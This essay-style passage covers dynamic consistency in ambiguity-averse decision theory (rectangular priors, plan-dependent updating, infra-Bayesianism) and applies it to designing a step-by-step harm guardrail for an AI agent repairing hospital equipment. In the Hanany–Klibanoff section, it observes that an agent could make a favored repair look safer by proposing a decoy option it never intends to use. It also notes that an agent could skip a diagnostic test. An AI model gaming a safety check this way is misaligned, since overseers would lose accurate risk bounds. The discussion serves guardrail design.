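Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, consider someone who satisfies the maxmin axioms at every point in time and ignores events that can no longer happen. If outcomes come only at the end, this person is dynamically consistent if and only if their set of distributions is rectangular and they update it prior by prior. Suppose the news will be exactly one of $E_1, \dots, E_n$. A set $\mathcal P$ is rectangular if it contains every distribution of the form

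$$Q = \sum_{i} P_0(E_i)\,P_i(\cdot \mid E_i), \qquad P_0, P_1, \dots, P_n \in \mathcal P$$

If you take the probabilities of the news from one member of the set, and the forecast that follows each piece of news from any other member, the combination is still in the set.

With a rectangular set, you can work out the worst case backward. First find the lowest expected utility $V_i(f)$ after each piece of news, and then the worst probabilities for the news itself:

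$$V(f) = \min_{P_0 \in \mathcal P} \sum_i P_0(E_i)\,V_i(f)$$

The weights in this sum are never negative, so an act that is at least as good as another after every possible piece of news is also at least as good in advance. If the set is not rectangular, the worst distribution for the whole act may not be the worst one after each piece of news, and the equation can fail.

The hospital's set is not rectangular. One distribution in the set gives the router no chance of being faulty. Under it, the cables are fine with probability 1/3, and if they are fine, the power unit is certainly to blame. Another distribution gives the router a 2/3 chance of being faulty. Under that one, the cables are certainly fine and the power unit is to blame with probability 1/3. If the cables are fine with probability 1/3, as in the first distribution, and the power unit is then to blame with probability 1/3, as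 in the second, the power unit's overall probability is 1/9. The opposite combination gives it a probability of 1. The power unit's probability therefore ranges from 1/9 to 1 in the smallest rectangular set that contains the original.

| | Before the test, original set | Before the test, enlarged set | After the cables pass, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Update | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

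With the enlarged set, the hospital plans from the start to update, and it sticks to that plan. But it has discarded the only probability it knew, the one-in-three chance that the power unit is at fault.

The drawback is smaller if there is less ambiguity to begin with. In Epstein and Schneider's version of the urn, the probability corresponding to the router's lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The enlarged set then puts the probability for the power unit between 1/5 and 5/9. This range is still wide enough to reverse the usual Ellsberg choice, and Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. They find dynamic consistency natural where people's beliefs are directly about the next step. In one of their examples, a quantity goes up or down by one in each period, and the chance that it goes up is always somewhere in the same interval around one half. Any collection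 of such one-step beliefs generates a rectangular set.

A guardrail with a risk budget can be in that position. In the earlier two-step example, the two models disagreed about which step carried a 1 percent chance of harm, so the plan had a 1 percent chance of harm under either model. The rectangular set also contains a distribution that gives each step a 1 percent chance, for a total of 1.99 percent. Adding the two harm bounds, which seemed too strict, gives almost the same figure.

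How far the set has to grow depends on what the hospital expects to observe. If a test would show whether the power unit is faulty, the original set is already rectangular, because every distribution in it gives that fault the same probability and the set includes every way of dividing the rest. The problem is worse if the agent may run either test. Enlarging the set for the cable test lowers the power unit's smallest probability to 1/9, and the new set is no longer rectangular for the power-unit test. Enlarging it for that test and then again for the cable test lowers the smallest probability to 1/81. If the set keeps being enlarged for each test in turn, it eventually includes distributions arbitrarily close to every possible one, and the harm bound for each repair approaches 1.

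Irrelevant observations can also raise the harm bound. In the example of the light on the server, the action has a known 1.5 percent chance of harm, but the enlarged set gives it a bound of 3 percent before anyone looks at the light. If a display showed one of 50 equally likely numbers instead, all the harm might happen with a single number, and the bound would be 75 percent. A designer can avoid this only by ruling out such connections between the display and the harm.

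### Panels of experts

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, apply the same enlargement to panels of experts who each have a probability distribution, such as climate scientists or the epidemiologists who advised governments early in the COVID-19 pandemic. As in the theory by Gilboa and colleagues, the government follows the unanimity rule when the experts agree. When they disagree, it applies a version of the precautionary principle and judges each policy by the expert most pessimistic about it. The unanimity rule is dynamically consistent by itself if every expert updates by Bayes' rule, but reversals appear when the precautionary rule settles disagreements.

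Bastianello and colleagues look for a larger panel that would prevent these reversals, and impose three conditions on it:

- It must accept the original panel's rankings of sure payoffs against bets on what the news will be.
- After the news, it must accept every ranking that the original panel then accepts.
- It must never agree on a ranking that the original panel did not agree on, so every original expert keeps a veto.

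They prove that the largest panel meeting these conditions is the smallest rectangular set containing the original one. Each added "expert" combines one member's forecast of the news with other members' opinions after it. Precautionary choice with this panel is dynamically consistent. Listening to a single expert would also give consistency, but Bastianello and colleagues see no objective way to select the best one.

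Using the enlarged panel can lead to a choice that every expert on the original panel would reject. In a version of their climate example, all the experts agree that the climate has a one-third chance of low sensitivity to carbon dioxide. They know nothing about how to divide the remaining probability between medium and high sensitivity, and will later learn whether sensitivity is high. The first policy succeeds only if sensitivity is low, and the second succeeds only if it is medium or high. Every expert gives the second policy twice the first one's chance of success. In the enlarged panel, the first policy's lowest chance is 1/9 and the second's is zero, so the government picks the first.

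Bastianello and colleagues regard this as a reasonable response to the extra ambiguity that the news will create. They also quote Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. That seems the better view for a public body. A government would struggle to justify choosing a policy that each of its advisers considered half as likely to work, just to avoid changing its mind later.

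### Dropping distributions that conflict with the plan

Another approach keeps the original set of distributions until news arrives, then discards some of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler described a family of such rules in 1993, including one that keeps only the distributions that gave the news the highest probability. Those rules depend on the news but not on the plan, so they do not prevent reversals. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007), Hanany and Klibanoff let the choice of which distributions to keep depend on the plan as well.

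They require only that, once the news arrives, the plan be at least as good as any other available act that would have had the same outcome if the news had been different. They show that no rule for updating maxmin preferences can also preserve the ranking of all such acts after the news.

Among the rules that meet the modest requirement, one keeps as many distributions as possible. It first finds the distributions under which the plan is still the best choice, and takes the plan's lowest expected utility among them. It then keeps every distribution under which the plan's expected utility is at least that high. Restarting is still the best choice if the router is at least as likely to be faulty as the power unit, so the hospital keeps the distributions under which the router has at least a 1/3 probability of being faulty.

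Now suppose that a bad cable would make either repair harmful, whereas before it made neither harmful. Before the test, updating has a known 2/3 chance of doing harm, while the chance for restarting could be as high as 1, so the hospital plans to update. After the test, it keeps only the distributions that give the router a probability of 1/3 or less.

| | Bad cable makes both repairs harmless | Bad cable makes both repairs harmful |
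|---|---|---|
| Plan if the cables are fine | Restart | Update |
| Power unit's probability after the test | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 |
| Harm bound for restarting | 1/2 | 1 |
| Harm bound for updating | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The bounds differ only because of what a bad cable would have done, so the price of this method is consequentialism.

The harm bound for a repair can also depend on which other options are available. Suppose the agent proposes a third repair, which is harmless if a cable is bad and otherwise has a known 40 percent chance of harm. Its harm bound before the test is 40 percent, so in the first column restarting remains the best plan. But the hospital can now keep only the distributions under which restarting is no worse than the third repair. The bound for restarting falls from 50 to 40 percent, though nobody has learned anything about the power unit. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that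 no consistent rule of this kind can ignore which other options were available. An agent that writes its own list of proposals could therefore make a favored repair look safer by adding another it never intends to carry out.

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) extends the method to variational preferences, the smooth rule and minimax regret. With the smooth rule, the person can keep every model and adjust the weights. In one example, an urn has two equally likely compositions, and the person learns that a ball drawn from it is not yellow. Bayes' rule gives the composition with fewer red balls a weight of 0.42. The adjusted weight is 0.46 if the person had planned to bet on black, and 0.38 if they had planned to bet on red or yellow. Hanany and Klibanoff argue that anyone choosing an update rule in advance would want one like this, because it leads to the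 choices that look best in advance. This is true, but the adjusted weights no longer estimate which composition the urn has.

### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps every distribution and attaches an extra number to each. It comes from AI safety research, where one concern is that an AI system cannot contain an exact model of a world that includes itself. The theory's hypotheses may therefore leave some probabilities unspecified, and an agent using it judges each action by its worst case over those probabilities.

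Each member of the set is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is a scale factor and $b$ is an offset. It gives an act $f$, described by its utilities, a value of $\lambda E_\mu[f] + b$, and the system uses the lowest value in the set. When it observes an event $L$, it changes each pair as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu_L,\; b + \lambda E_\mu[g \cdot 1_{\text{not } L}]\big)$$

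Here $\mu_L$ is the part of $\mu$ that lies in $L$, without rescaling it to sum to one, and $g$ gives the utilities the system would have received if $L$ had not happened. The system then rescales the whole set at once, which does not change how it ranks acts.

In the hospital example, let an outcome without harm be worth 1 and a harmful one 0, and let $r$ be the probability that the router is at fault. After the test rules out the cables, the remaining probabilities are 1/3 for the power unit and $r$ for the router. Either repair would have been harmless if a cable had been bad, which had probability $2/3 - r$, so $2/3 - r$ goes into the offset.

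$$\text{Restart: } r + \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - r\right) = \tfrac{2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{Update: } \tfrac{1}{3} + \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - r\right) = 1 - r$$

The lowest values are 2/3 for restarting and 1/3 for updating, as they were before the test, so the hospital keeps its plan. This works in general because the two terms add up to the expected utility of the whole plan, as judged in advance. But this method also violates consequentialism. If a bad cable would have made both repairs harmful, the offset would be zero, the lowest values would be 0 for restarting and 1/3 for updating, and the hospital would update.

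*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind that learns from rewards. When the agent had a single distribution with no probabilities left open, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. The paper also tests it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind. The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it left the smaller prize whenever the accuracy was above 55 percent, which is the best policy.

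Their most informative experiment has two slot machines, one paying out 30 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better machine also has some chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a prior probability for it. Regret here means the expected reward an agent lost compared with someone who knew the true world.

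| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Unlike the bandit simulation by Bengio and colleagues, this test includes agents with a badly mistaken prior. Worst-case choice protected the agent from that mistake. It was no better than a correct prior when most worlds were risky, and it led to high regret when most were safe. An agent that plays the worse machine 99 times in a safe world has a regret of 39.6.

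The experiment provides little evidence about the offset. None of the other agents combined worst-case choice with ordinary prior-by-prior updating, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new update rule from that of caution. Consistency matters in plans of several steps, but the problems included none, and Aryal and colleagues leave them to future work.

### Whether the tree is the right one

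Brian Hill argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2019) that the charge of inconsistency often depends on a mistake about what people expect to learn. In his example, an investor considers a company that is testing a drug. As with Ellsberg's urn, the investor has solid evidence for a one-third chance of regular performance, but none about how the remaining two-thirds divides between good and bad. Before the results, the investor prefers a bet that pays if performance is good or bad to one that pays if it is regular or bad. After learning only that performance is not bad, the investor prefers the second bet, which can now pay only if performance is regular.

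The usual argument that this is inconsistent assumes that the investor expected to learn exactly whether performance was bad. But the company might publish nothing, in which case the investor would still prefer the first bet. The investor's preference then differs between the possible situations, so dynamic consistency does not determine which bet the investor should prefer in advance. Hill proves that ambiguity aversion, consequentialism and dynamic consistency are compatible when one applies the last condition to the situations the person actually has in mind.

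Hill also proves that if someone is consistent in this sense and expects to learn exactly one event from a fixed list, their set must be rectangular for that list. Anyone with the usual Ellsberg preferences must therefore expect to learn something else. The result is a reason to use rectangular sets whenever an adviser and a client have agreed on what the client may learn. Hill adds that people who dislike ambiguity turn down free information only when accepting it would mean losing other information they had expected.

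In Hill's numerical example, though, consistency still turns a known probability into a range. The company publishes nothing with probability 2/3, and the investor's set gives regular performance a probability between 28 and 47 percent, despite solid evidence for one third. Hill notes that other sets can also be consistent, so this may be avoidable.

The argument is a good reminder to list every result a test may have, including an inconclusive one. The hospital can still switch to the update when the test clearly rules out the cables, but according to the argument, the switch need not be inconsistent. This defense is weaker for a guardrail than for an investor, because the guardrail's designer specifies both the set and the list of possible results. If the two do not fit together, the designer cannot explain the mismatch by appealing to results that are not on the list.

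### Which other rules can work backward

Few rules other than maxmin allow the convenient backward calculation. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) studies choices among streams of outcomes under two main conditions. Preferences are monotone if a plan is at least as good as another whenever its discounted total utility is higher in every state. They are recursive if they are dynamically consistent, do not depend on past outcomes, and do not change when everything moves one period later.

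Together with some standard conditions, these imply that adding a fixed amount of utility to a plan in every state must raise the plan's value by exactly that amount. Suppose you receive a sure benefit this month and start an uncertain plan next month. A recursive calculation adds the benefit to the discounted value of the plan. A calculation made in advance over the whole stream adds the benefit to the total in every state, then values the result. The two calculations have to agree, so the addition must raise the value by exactly the benefit.

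Attitudes to ambiguity therefore cannot depend on how well off a person is. The result also holds when people learn over time. If the person is uncertainty averse as well, only variational preferences remain, which include the maxmin rule and multiplier preferences. Hill's stakes rule is ruled out because making every outcome worse by the same amount raises the stakes, which can enlarge the set and lower an act's value by more than that amount. Marinacci and colleagues report a related result by Savochkin and co-authors for the smooth rule. Of the curved functions the rule could use, only the exponential one keeps attitudes to ambiguity independent of how well off the person is.

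Multiplier preferences can be consistent without enlarging anything. Hanany and Klibanoff show that, under a large class of consistent update rules, updating only requires applying Bayes' rule to the reference distribution. For the light on the server, suppose the two theories have equal weight, and count each combination of a theory and a color as a separate state. Two of the four states carry a 3 percent risk of harm and two carry none. At θ = 10, the figure for harm is about 1.6 percent. It is the same after a red light, when two equally likely states remain, one at 3 percent and one at zero.

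This version needs a prior over all the combinations and satisfies the sure-thing principle across them. It cannot produce the usual choices when the states are the colors of Ellsberg's urn. It therefore becomes consistent by giving up the feature that motivated the maxmin rule, though it still gives some extra weight to bad possibilities.

### What a step-by-step harm checker could use

A guardrail that allows or blocks each step needs a figure that is not below the present danger. Suppose, as before, that the wrong repair causes an outage 2.7 percent of the time and the cutoff C is 2 percent. The methods that work with the hospital's set give restarting these figures:

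| Method | Before the test | After the cables pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original set, updated prior by prior | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Enlarged rectangular set | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Set that depends on the plan | 0.9% | 1.35% |
| Infra-Bayesian value, expressed as harm | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If the router is sound and the cables pass the test, the power unit must be faulty, and restarting has a 2.7 percent chance of causing an outage. The last two methods would allow the restart. The plan-dependent set has dropped this possibility because it conflicts with the plan, and the infra-Bayesian figure still counts the safety of a case that the test has ruled out. Both methods may suit an agent that wants to carry out the plan it judged best in advance, but neither bounds the danger of the next step.

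A rectangular set gives such a bound, and enlarging a set to make it rectangular never changes the figures after the news. A guardrail that updates prior by prior and checks only the next step therefore uses the right figure when it checks that step. The enlarged set is useful for telling the agent in advance which steps the guardrail will allow, so that it does not start a repair it cannot finish.

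Rectangularity does not prevent the reversals that a fixed cutoff causes even without ambiguity. The guardrail can prevent them by approving a plan only if each step would pass after every test result that leads to it. At the outset, it would then reject the plan to restart, since 2.7 percent is above C, and approve the plan to update, whose bound is 1.8 percent.

The 2024 guardrail would need one more change, because it drops theories when their posterior weight becomes too low and can readmit them later. Epstein and Schneider's theorem requires the person to update every distribution. A designer could fix the plausible set when a task begins and only update its members until the task ends. If the true theory is in the set at the start, it stays there, so the bound remains correct. But an alarming theory would also stay until the end of the task, even if the data soon discredited it.

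None of this removes the agent's reason to skip the cable test, since restarting without it still passes. The designer could use the enlarged set whether or not the agent runs the test, but would then be treating a risk as 2.7 percent when the records show 0.9 percent. Requiring the cable test before any repair is simpler and doesn't overstate the risk. The same requirement would be a mistake for the light on the server, where looking first would block the action without giving the hospital any information it could use to make the action safer.
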